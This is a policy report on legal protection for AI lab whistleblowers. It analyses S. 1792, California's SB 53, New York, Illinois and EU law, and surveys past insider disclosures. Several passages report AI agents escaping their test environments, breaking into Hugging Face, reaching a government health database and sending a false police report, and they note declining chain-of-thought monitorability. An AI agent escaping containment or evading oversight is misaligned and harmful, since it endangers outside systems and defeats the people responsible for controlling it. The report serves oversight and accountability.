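Suppose a lab runs hundreds of research agents at a time in a test environment meant to keep them off the internet. A researcher finds that the agents can get online anyway. Her tests suggest that they could then disrupt hospital computer systems, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. She tells her manager, who keeps the agents running but starts a weekly review of their logs. No law forbids any of this, and the lab's safety framework contains no promise about it.

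Even as a covered employee, she would probably have no protection under SB 53 unless she also foresaw enough deaths or injuries to count as a catastrophe. S. 1792 has no such threshold. Its phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees, and judges have been interpreting it for three decades. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be.

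The researcher's test results would help her on all of these points. A colleague whose only concern was that AI research was moving too fast would have a much weaker claim, and Bullock and Arnold expect the bill would probably not protect reports about highly speculative future harms.

She would also have to address the bill's phrase "failure to appropriately respond". Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to delete it. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, they point out that no other federal whistleblower law has this test and that the bill doesn't define an appropriate response. A whistleblower might have to show both that the danger existed and that the company handled it badly, while the company could cite any response, however cosmetic. Here, the company would cite its weekly log review.

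The rest of the bill reduces that problem somewhat. It protects a person who "reasonably believes" that the conduct she reports is an AI violation, so the researcher wouldn't have to prove that the review was inadequate. She could argue that a weekly check is plainly too slow for agents that might escape and do damage within an hour.

Her first conversation with her manager may have been riskier. The company had not yet had a chance to respond, so she was reporting a danger, not a failure to deal with one. If the manager had fired her then, the company could have argued that the bill didn't apply. Deleting the phrase would remove that argument too.

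S. 1792 may not protect disclosures of trade secrets, because it covers only a "lawful act" of providing information. The federal trade secret exemption covers confidential reports of a suspected violation of law, but the bill calls some failures "AI violations" without making them illegal. If the researcher gave a regulator secret code to show how the agents got out, the company might therefore argue that she disclosed it unlawfully. She would be safer describing her results in general terms and letting officials ask for the code.

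### What a whistleblower could win

If the company fired her, she would first complain to the Department of Labor. As in California, she would need to show only that her report contributed to the firing. If the department had not ruled within 180 days, she could take the case to federal court and ask for a jury. A contract could not waive these rights or force her into arbitration first, whereas SB 53 leaves arbitration agreements in place.

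S. 1792 allows several years for the lawsuit, but the earlier complaint to the department seems to be due within 90 days, because the bill borrows the complaint procedure from an aviation whistleblower law with that deadline. A researcher who spent four months looking for a new job before calling a lawyer might be too late.

If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. It isn't clear whether back pay would include equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Double back pay for a year out of work would be about $1.1 million with equity, but about $480,000 to $620,000 without it. She might also lose equity from earlier years that was worth several times her salary.

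The bill would not fine a company for retaliating. Gitau and colleagues propose penalties of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, that would be as much as $50 million, compared with California's $10,000. They also propose making deliberate retaliation a crime for the managers responsible.

### People the bill would still miss

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, August 2026) calls S. 1792 the strongest proposal before Congress but finds three significant gaps in the current bills: the uncertainty about equity, the treatment of secrecy agreements, and the treatment of people the lab doesn't pay.

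S. 1792 would stop a company from using a non-disclosure agreement against someone who had made a protected report, but the company could still ask staff to sign one, which may be enough to keep them quiet. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the approach of the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose Rule 21F-17 prohibits imposing such an agreement at all. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty. Sayidali and colleagues concede that companies keep writing these agreements, so a similar rule for AI would probably reduce the problem without ending it.

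The bill leaves a gap for outsiders the company doesn't pay, because its definition of "employer" requires the company to pay the person for work. For example, METR pays its own staff who work at Anthropic. The bill would stop METR from punishing one of them for reporting to a regulator, but it would not clearly stop Anthropic from ending that person's access. Academics and volunteers who test models would be in a similar position.

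Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone to whom a company gives access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They cite the history of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at public companies. Grassley and others who wrote the Act complained that the Department of Labor had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases because it read the law too narrowly. Many of the dismissed cases came from people who worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress changed the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries.

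Going that far for AI evaluators could reduce their access to labs. Companies let them in voluntarily, and a lab that feared a lawsuit whenever it ended a pilot might admit fewer. Sayidali and colleagues accept that a lab can fairly cut off a tester who breaks its terms of service. A law would have to allow this, and it would work best if companies also had a duty to admit evaluators.

A contractor who works for the lab directly would gain a lot from S. 1792, but the bill has an important gap. If he reported that a script was approving experiments that the company's framework said a person must approve, he would be reporting a breach of California law. The only legal breaches S. 1792 covers are federal ones, so it would protect him only if he could show that the script created a substantial and specific danger. Gitau and colleagues would add violations of state AI laws to the bill.

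Many researchers at AI companies are in the United States on visas that depend on their employer. S. 1792 doesn't mention immigration status, and the double back pay it offers would do little for someone who has had to leave the country. Gitau and colleagues suggest letting whistleblowers on these visas stay and work for up to two years, with renewals while the complaint is pending.

Gitau and colleagues' most contentious proposal is to protect some employees who go to the press. An employee would be protected if her reports to the company or the authorities had not led to adequate action, or if she reasonably believed either that the danger was serious and imminent or that reporting would be futile. Bullock and Arnold think the bill sensibly limits reports of danger to officials and people inside the company, because this keeps technical secrets from competitors. Gitau and colleagues exclude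 classified information from their proposal but set no similar limit for trade secrets. The case for allowing disclosure to the press is strongest when the danger is imminent, since an official may not act in time. It is weaker when an employee merely expects officials to ignore her, because the protection then depends much more on her own judgement.

### The bill's path through Congress

Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat who co-sponsored S. 1792, argued for it by saying that technology companies know far more about the risks of their products than regulators do, according to Senator Coons's office (2025). U.S. Senate records show that the bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on 15 May 2025. In the House, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced a companion bill. The next month, 22 groups wrote to the Senate committee's chairman,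 Bill Cassidy, to support it, according to Senator Chuck Grassley's office. Bullock and Arnold had noticed no substantial opposition from industry by then.

A year later, in June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the bill, still listed the referral to committee as the latest action.

On 24 June, Grassley and Coons then submitted nearly identical protections as an amendment, SA 6115, to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also said the amendment extended protection to contractors, although S. 1792 already covers independent contractors.

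The Congressional Record for that day, published by govinfo, lists SA 6115 among more than 200 amendments. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which means only that senators could call it up later. Cooper and Burke (2026) reported in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's version had got no further than the Armed Services Committee. The amendment therefore still depended on a floor vote or on the negotiators who write the final text. Any bill the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

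A less ambitious bill, the Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act, has moved faster. It would protect people who work for federal contractors when a government employee orders the retaliation. The Senate passed it without objection in May 2026, according to congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), and it was on the House's list of business for 30 November (Newsroom America, 2026).

That bill is not specific to AI, but it builds on laws that already protect people at companies with federal contracts who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A researcher whose lab works for the Department of Defense might be protected today if she reported such a danger, even if it broke no law. Her case would be stronger if the danger came from the government work, and she would probably need a lawyer to tell her whether the law requires that connection.

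### Other federal bills and the threat to state law

The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, also contains whistleblower protections for AI employees. Sayidali and colleagues praise these protections more cautiously than those in S. 1792. The rest of the draft could matter more to whistleblowers, because it would change which rules they can report a company for breaking.

Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes a draft that appears to be this one. Companies would have to report incidents to federal regulators, and each violation could cost them up to $1 million a day. For three years, the draft would also preempt, or override, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. General state laws, such as consumer protection statutes, would remain in force.

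California's section 1102.5 should survive the draft because it covers every industry. But it protects people who report a violation of law, and the draft would suspend the SB 53 duties that an AI company is most likely to violate. An engineer who reported a broken promise in her company's framework might no longer be reporting a violation. Section 1102.5 also covers federal law, so she could still report a breach of the new federal duties.

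SB 53's whistleblower sections are more exposed to federal preemption. California could argue that these sections regulate employment rather than the development of models. A company could reply that they apply only to frontier developers and belong to a frontier safety law. If the company won, safety staff would lose the anonymous reporting channel and their state right to report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. They would have to rely on whatever the federal law offered instead.

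The draft would probably not block California's lawsuit against OpenAI, or at least not the part based on the Unfair Competition Law, which applies to all kinds of businesses. A ruling for the state could therefore still widen what employees may report under section 1102.5, even while SB 53 was suspended.

S. 1792 has no preemption clause, so it would add to California's protections rather than replace them. Some legislators support both the bill's protections and preemption of state AI laws. Obernolte, for example, co-sponsored the House version and also led an attempt in 2025 to block state AI laws. In a December 2025 letter, a coalition of whistleblower groups supported S. 1792 but opposed preemption.

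A federal safety rule could help whistleblowers even if the bill that contained it never mentioned them. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Representative Suhas Subramanyam asked for a September committee session on the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, and wanted to add language on containing AI systems because of the Hugging Face break-in. If federal law required labs to contain their agents, the researcher in the hospital example could report a violation without having to argue about how dangerous the agents were or whether a weekly review was an appropriate response. Section 1102.5 would then protect her in California even if Congress never passed S. 1792.

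### New York, Illinois and the European Union

| Law or bill | Who has protection | Can they report a danger that breaks no law? | Can they go to the press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Employees | Only covered employees, and only for a catastrophic risk | No |
| S. 1792 (proposed) | Employees and independent contractors | Yes, if the company fails to respond appropriately | No |
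| New York: Labor Law section 740 | Employees and independent contractors | Yes | No |
| Illinois: Whistleblower Act | Employees | Yes | No |
| European Union: Whistleblower Directive and AI Act | Employees, contractors, volunteers, board members and others | Only if the conduct defeats the purpose of an EU rule | Yes, under certain conditions |

New York's protection comes from its general labour law, so it applies to AI companies of any size. It covers people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, regardless of how the company responded. They must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions that include some imminent and serious dangers. This law would protect the researcher in the hospital example better than anything California offers. But it mainly helps people who work in New York, and OpenAI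 and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco.

Sayidali and colleagues write that state laws generally protect only reports of illegal conduct, with New York as the exception. Illinois has offered similar protection since January 2025, when an amendment extended its Whistleblower Act to reports of substantial and specific dangers. Employees in Illinois need only a good-faith belief, which is easier to show than the reasonable belief that New York requires. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, according to Tech Policy Press, and any duty in that law gives employees another violation to report. If Congress adopted the preemption clause, the general whistleblower laws of both states would probably survive, but their frontier safety laws would not.

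The European Union protects the widest range of people. Its Whistleblower Directive covers the self-employed, trainees, volunteers, shareholders, board members and the staff of contractors and suppliers, so it could include many outside evaluators. A person may go to the press if she has reported to the authorities and they have not acted properly in time, or if she has good reason to believe the public is in imminent danger. Once she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, the employer has to prove that the two were unconnected.

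The AI Act applies the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act, and the EU's AI Office has a dedicated channel for them, which Gitau and colleagues call the first in the world to specialise in AI. But the Act generally doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a system on the market or into service. The agents in the hospital example are still in a test environment, so if a researcher in Paris reported them, there might be no breach for the Directive to cover. She would have a stronger case once the company began using the agents in its ordinary work.

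## What have AI lab insiders disclosed so far?

Since 2023, people inside AI companies have written to boards, signed open letters, complained to regulators and resigned in public. Most warned about the dangers of AI in general or objected to contracts that kept staff quiet, and a few described a specific fault or misdeed. No insider is known to have given evidence that a lab had broken a safety rule in its internal research, the kind of report enforcement would depend on.

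### Agreements that kept former staff quiet

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali and colleagues write that he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI required departing staff to sign such agreements to keep their vested equity, and the policy attracted little notice until the press reported it in May 2024. The Information, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI has since removed the policy.

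Kokotajlo exposed a contract that could have silenced anyone who had worked on OpenAI's research, though the contract contained no information about the research itself. His disclosure led to a clearer change than almost any other from a lab, probably because the agreement itself was the evidence and OpenAI could fix the problem by rewriting it. An engineer who says her team skipped a safety check has no document to prove it unless she takes records from the company.

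Whistleblowers also asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements with staff. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that they accused the company of making staff give up their right to SEC whistleblower payments and get its consent before giving information to federal authorities. If so, the agreements may have broken the SEC's Rule 21F-17. This complaint was unusual among disclosures from AI labs because it concerned an existing rule and an investigator could check it by reading a few pages. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how it responded to the complaint.

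In the "right to warn" letter of June 2024, AI lab insiders complained about confidentiality agreements and warned about AI. According to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower protections*, 11 of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were a former Google DeepMind employee and a current one who had also worked at Anthropic. Six signatories withheld their names, including everyone who still worked at OpenAI. Some signatories said they feared retaliation, "given the history of such cases across the industry".

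The signatories described no particular incident. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws wouldn't protect them because those laws focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them "are not yet regulated". In 2024 there were few safety rules they could have accused a lab of breaking. Their letter influenced legislators. Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025), in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*, note that New Jersey's Assembly passed a non-binding resolution in January 2025 urging AI companies to make voluntary commitments to staff who raise concerns about risk.

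### Warnings about the direction of research

The July 2026 letter from more than 1,300 employees dealt more directly with internal research than any earlier public statement from lab staff. IFP broke the letter's argument into three claims: companies are close to fully automating AI research, automation would pose serious risks, and building the option to "pace" it would be a good response. IFP found some evidence for the first claim but thought the other two were hard to measure and rested more on qualitative arguments.

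The letter offered no evidence for these claims, but it showed how many people with direct knowledge were worried, including 394 OpenAI employees. No signatory is publicly known to have lost a job for signing, although OpenAI later fired the employee who coined the term "pacing", citing other reasons. IFP lists OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei among the industry leaders who have suggested they would support managing the pace of development.

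Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and racing towards AI that improves itself. He thought their safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure on them, though he didn't claim it was fake. He also thought that researchers who saw the dangers kept going because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

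Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", that is, to make such a system reliably do what people intend. Hubinger was giving his own view, but in one respect he disclosed more than Coxon had, because he was a senior employee describing the progress of work he was responsible for.

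Coxon resigned and left the industry. His post had more than 100 million views within days, and three senators who had disagreed about AI backed the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Julie Menin, speaker of New York's City Council, asked him to testify at a hearing on 5 October.

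David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public around the same time. He had spent three and a half years there and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic, he said that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures". He also argued that these failures are growing as its systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

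California bans AI developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risk. Robinson wrote OpenAI's safety reports and might have known whether they misled the public in this way, but he isn't reported to have accused the company of it. He blamed its culture instead, and his example, the Hugging Face break-in, was already public.

### Dismissals with disputed reasons

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI until the company fired him in April 2024. That June, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo in 2023 warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its model weights and research secrets. He said he sent the memo to some board members after a security incident, and the company gave him a formal warning for doing so.

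OpenAI later accused Aschenbrenner of leaking. He said the alleged leak was a planning document he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. He also said the company had told him he was being fired, rather than warned again, because of the memo. OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

His memo was more useful for enforcement than most public warnings because it described a weakness that someone could check. But no AI safety law required OpenAI to fix it. If Congress passed S. 1792, the law would protect a similar report as the disclosure of a security vulnerability. In California, a large developer's safety framework must cover the security of its unreleased model weights, so an employee might now be able to report the same weakness as a breach of that framework.

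In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and think this alone may discourage her former colleagues from speaking up. The launch she opposed did not involve internal research.

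OpenAI dismissed safety staff members Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in the autumn, adding three more to its earlier dismissals. It said on 1 October that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The company did not say publicly what the information was. A week later the three published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees disputing that explanation.

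Each gave a different account:

- **Korbak** was the technical contact for METR when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes he followed the company's policies, which it was still developing during the investigation.
- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. He says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
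- **Wang** had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting, and says the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and, by her account, told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI told NPR that the three fired employees had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). It also shared a memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Both sides describe documents and conversations that outsiders haven't seen, so readers can't tell who is right.

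The three researchers describe their contact with outsiders as part of their jobs, and none claims to have acted as a whistleblower. In their letter, they don't accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, but they do give a warning about internal research. Developers often check what an AI system is doing by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The researchers wrote that this monitoring is becoming less reliable, and that Korbak had been looking for the cause of such a decline in OpenAI's Astra-class models.

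They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or restrict outside assessors. OpenAI did appoint METR as an embedded assessor in November, though on narrower terms than it had promised.

In both Aschenbrenner's case and theirs, the dispute was partly about sharing information with outside researchers. An employee who isn't sure whether a danger is real may want to ask an outside expert before accusing anyone. But SB 53 doesn't protect reports to an outside evaluator such as METR, so she may be safer making a formal accusation than asking for a second opinion.

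### Specific allegations

Some insiders have reported specific problems. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer told the company's board and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, that Microsoft's Copilot Designer image generator was producing violent content alongside images of children. Cortese and colleagues write that Microsoft allegedly continued to market the product without significant changes. Officials could use the product themselves to see what he meant, which they could not do with a system that existed only inside a lab.

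Suchir Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher, published a detailed analysis that questioned whether the company's methods of training ChatGPT were legal and ethical. He was reportedly preparing to testify in the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI when he died in November 2024. The authorities ruled his death a suicide. His analysis concerned work inside a lab, but the possible breach was of copyright law. The Times had already sued when he spoke out, so he was adding an insider's evidence to an existing dispute.

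The most detailed public allegation about internal model development comes from China. In July 2025 the research group HonestAGI compared Huawei's newly released Pangu Pro model with Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. It found a correlation of 0.927 between their weights, while similar models usually score no higher than 0.7. This suggested that Huawei hadn't trained its model independently. Huawei acknowledged only that it had referred to open-source code, which it called common practice.

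AI Whistleblower Initiative's *INSIDE AI #16* (2025) summarises allegations posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code, by someone who claimed to work at Huawei. The writer said a team called the Small Model Lab had repeatedly taken the weights of competitors' models and presented the results as its own work. The team allegedly did this with Qwen and then with DeepSeek-V3, which it used to build a much larger model. The writer also reported hearing from colleagues that the team deliberately trained on bad data to hide traces of Qwen.

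This account could be useful to an investigator because it named the team, the models it had copied and the method of concealment. Its limits as evidence were that the writer was anonymous and knew about the concealment only from colleagues, and that the alleged misconduct was copying, not a danger to the public. Outsiders had found the first sign of a problem because Huawei had released the model's weights. If Huawei had kept the model for internal use, HonestAGI would have had nothing to compare, and the insider's account would have been the only evidence.

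Someone also told The Information in 2026 about new OpenAI model designs that would supposedly be harder to monitor. The three dismissed researchers mention this leak in their letter, deny being the source and say they don't know who was. No law bans such designs, but if one did, a leak like this could alert a regulator before the company released anything.

### What company policies promise

After the dispute over exit agreements, OpenAI published a whistleblowing policy called the *Raising Concerns Policy*. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), the policy sets out which violations it covers, how staff can report them (including through an "Integrity Line"), and how the company investigates. In it, OpenAI also promises confidentiality and forbids retaliation.

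Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticises OpenAI's whistleblowing policy as too general about the protections it guarantees. Most OpenAI employees work at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and they could lose valuable future payouts. Reports also go through the company's legal team, which would have to defend OpenAI against the employee if the complaint became a lawsuit.

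Other companies have been slower to publish their whistleblowing policies. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025), a nonprofit that supports insiders, found in July of that year that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had not published theirs. One company, which The Information doesn't name, responded to the group's campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. In the Future of Life Institute's November survey, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Anthropic and xAI said they had policies but kept them private, and the Chinese company Z.ai declined to answer. Anthropic has since released its policy.

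Publishing a whistleblowing policy lets staff and outsiders compare a company's promises with its conduct, but it doesn't resolve disputes like those at OpenAI over why the company fired particular people. OpenAI forbids retaliation for raising concerns and says it has never dismissed anyone for doing so. A court could demand internal messages about a firing, but only if an employee sued and the case wasn't sent to private arbitration.

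### How many insiders reported a breach?

The table sorts the disclosures by subject and shows whether each one identified a law that a company might have broken.

| Disclosure | Main subject | Internal research? | Law or rule at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's memo, 2023 | Weak security | Yes | None reported |
| Kokotajlo's refusal to sign, 2024 | Contract | No | None reported |
| Complaint to the SEC, 2024 | Contract | No | Ban on agreements that impede reports to the SEC |
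| "Right to warn" letter, 2024 | General danger and contracts | Partly | None |
| Microsoft engineer, 2024 | Faulty product | No | None reported |
| Balaji's analysis, 2024 | Training methods | Yes | Copyright law |
| Huawei account, 2025 | Copied models | Yes | None reported |
| OpenAI executive, 2026 | Product launch | No | None reported |
| Letter on pacing, 2026 | General danger | Yes | None |
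| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | General danger | Yes | None |
| Robinson's resignation, 2026 | General danger and company culture | Partly | None reported |
| Letter by three dismissed researchers, 2026 | Their dismissal and weaker monitoring | Yes | None |
| Leak about model designs, 2026 | Research that may be hard to monitor | Yes | None |

Two of the 13 disclosures pointed to an identifiable law, and neither law was about AI safety. Several others, such as Aschenbrenner's memo and the Huawei account, contained facts that an investigator could check. They might have been reports of a breach if a suitable rule had existed at the time.

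The first seven cases in the table don't count against the view that insiders would report breaches, because they happened before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The six from 2026 are a slightly better test, but they include only cases that became public. SB 53 protects reports to officials but not to journalists, so people with evidence of a breach have good reason to stay out of the news. The public record therefore probably underrepresents specific reports relative to general warnings.

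### What the silence could mean

No insider is publicly known to have made a formal complaint under SB 53. The companies may not have broken any of its rules, violations may have gone unreported, or employees may have made reports that the state is keeping confidential, as the law allows.

Things have almost certainly gone wrong inside labs. If the figures in California's lawsuit are right, at least some OpenAI staff knew about more than 50 loss-of-control incidents that the company had not made public, and nobody is known to have revealed them. But those incidents weren't necessarily breaches of SB 53, and an employee who reported one to the state would have had no reason to say so publicly.

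The best-known incident came to light without a whistleblower. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI had "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped their testing environment. An employee who noticed those signs might have reported them in time, but better whistleblower protection would have made no difference if nobody noticed them.

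Other incidents became public in similar ways. NPR reports that OpenAI has been reviewing what its agents did in recent months and notifying organisations whose systems they affected. In November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same California competition law the state is using. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites news reports that agents gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to Philadelphia's police. Those agents had reached systems outside the labs, where other people could notice them.

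The Attorney General's first annual summary of whistleblower reports, due by January 2027, may show whether safety staff have been reporting confidentially. If it contains no reports, the public still won't know whether the labs followed the rules or their employees kept quiet.

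## What other industries show about who reports and why

Public disclosures from AI labs are too few and too recent to show how often insiders report a breach, or why. Fraud investigators, financial regulators and historians have much longer records. These suggest that employees uncover a good deal of wrongdoing and often suffer for it, though most cases differ from AI research in important ways.

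### How much fraud tips uncover

Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, call whistleblower protections "extremely effective" because they surface 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. They cite a 2018 law review article, but the numbers closely match an older survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE). ACFE's *2016 Report to the Nations* (2016) found that tips first exposed 39.1% of the frauds in its sample and internal audit 16.5%. The gap has since widened slightly, to 43% for tips and 15% for internal audit in ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026).

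ACFE asks fraud examiners to describe the largest case each has recently investigated. Its 2026 report covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers. In each case, the examiner had finished the investigation and was reasonably sure who did it.

The 43% is therefore a share of solved cases and leaves out every fraud that nobody discovered. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) acknowledged that its cases were a tiny fraction of the total. If investigators solved 100 frauds while another 900 went unnoticed, tips would have exposed 43 out of 1,000, or about 4%.

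Many of the tips came from outsiders. In 2026, employees sent 55% of them, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. Another 14% were anonymous, and some of those may also have come from employees. Known employees therefore exposed about 24% of the frauds, which is well below 40% but still more than internal audit found. An unreleased AI system would produce no tips from customers.

The survey also doesn't measure the effect of legal protection. It counts a clerk who tells her boss about a colleague's inflated expenses as a whistleblower, whether or not any law protects her. Whistleblowers who told a person, instead of using a hotline or form, most often went to their direct supervisor. Organisations with a formal reporting channel had a smaller median loss ($100,000, against $150,000 for those without one), but they may also have had better controls in general.

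The biggest difference from AI research is that the employer is the victim in all of ACFE's cases, and a company usually wants to know who is stealing from it. But if a lab skips a safety check to save time, the lab may benefit, and the manager who receives the complaint may have given the order. Van Loo (2026) argues in the *Virginia Law Review* that American whistleblower protections are strongest when employees help shareholders, such as by reporting embezzlement or securities fraud.

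In ACFE's 2016 survey, external auditors first detected only 3.8% of the frauds, and automated IT controls 1.3%. These figures depend on how many companies used each method and how hard they looked, so they don't measure how well inspectors or software work. A tool that few companies had installed would have found few frauds even if it worked very well. The survey can't show what a regulator's software would find if it compared every experiment at a lab with the lab's approval log.

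### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

Fraud surveys reveal little about why people come forward. Ethan Beri of Oxford and Mauricio Baker of RAND, who also led the study of verification methods discussed earlier, examined this question in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, which works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, span 15 industries, and include those of Chelsea Manning, who leaked American military documents, and Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud.

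Beri and Baker spent between 90 minutes and three hours on a typical case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work. They tried to record 58 facts about each. When the sources didn't settle a question, Beri and Baker gave a range. For example, at least 17 of the 30 people suffered retaliation and three more may have, so the range is 57% to 67%.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
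| Worked for the organisation at fault | At least 90% |
| Had a moral motive, alone or with others | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Made their first report to someone outside the organisation | 50% |
| Made their last report to someone outside | At least 83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57% to 67% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43% to 57% |

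The typical whistleblower was an established professional in a large organisation. The average age was 45, at least half had a postgraduate degree, and about 80% of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives. At least 90% understood the general nature and scale of the wrongdoing. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering it.

At least 43% of them had to overcome a fear of retaliation, at least 47% social pressure, and at least 40% doubt that anyone would act on what they said. A law against retaliation addresses only the first of these. People may also need to see that a regulator has investigated earlier reports.

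The move from internal to external reports suggests that many people went to outsiders after their own organisation had disappointed them. A regulator that heard only about those cases would have a poor idea of how often breaches happened.

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample includes only people whose reports succeeded. It leaves out whistleblowers who were ignored and people who knew about wrongdoing but kept quiet. This matters most for the finding on motives, because if 87% of the people who stayed silent also had strong moral feelings about what they saw, morality would not explain who reports. Beri and Baker collected notes on the whistleblowers' colleagues for comparison, but the information was too patchy to publish.

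The cases are also famous, so they probably understate how often whistleblowers stay anonymous. Journalists can tell a better story about a named person, and someone who stays anonymous is less likely to end up on a list. Fame may also inflate the figures for external reports and retaliation, because an engineer who told her manager about a fault, saw it fixed and kept her job would not be on Wikipedia.

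Even without these biases, 30 cases would give only rough estimates. Four people sought anonymity, and if the sample had been drawn at random from all whistleblowers, the true share who seek it could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 31%.

Beri and Baker cite outside support for some of the findings. According to the SEC, 62% of the whistleblowers it rewarded were insiders, and a British study also found that people turned to more independent recipients over time. The evidence that most whistleblowers are insiders is fairly good, but it doesn't show how many insiders come forward.

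Reporting may be harder at AI labs than at the organisations in the sample, which had a median of about 38,000 employees. Scher and colleagues estimate that all the top AI companies together have about 5,000 technical staff. Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as tight-knit, so a researcher who reports her employer may lose friends and future colleagues as well as her job.

### How the SEC pays for information

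Supporters of AI whistleblower rewards most often take the SEC's programme as their model. Under a 2010 law, the SEC pays people who voluntarily provide original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions of more than $1 million. They receive 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects.

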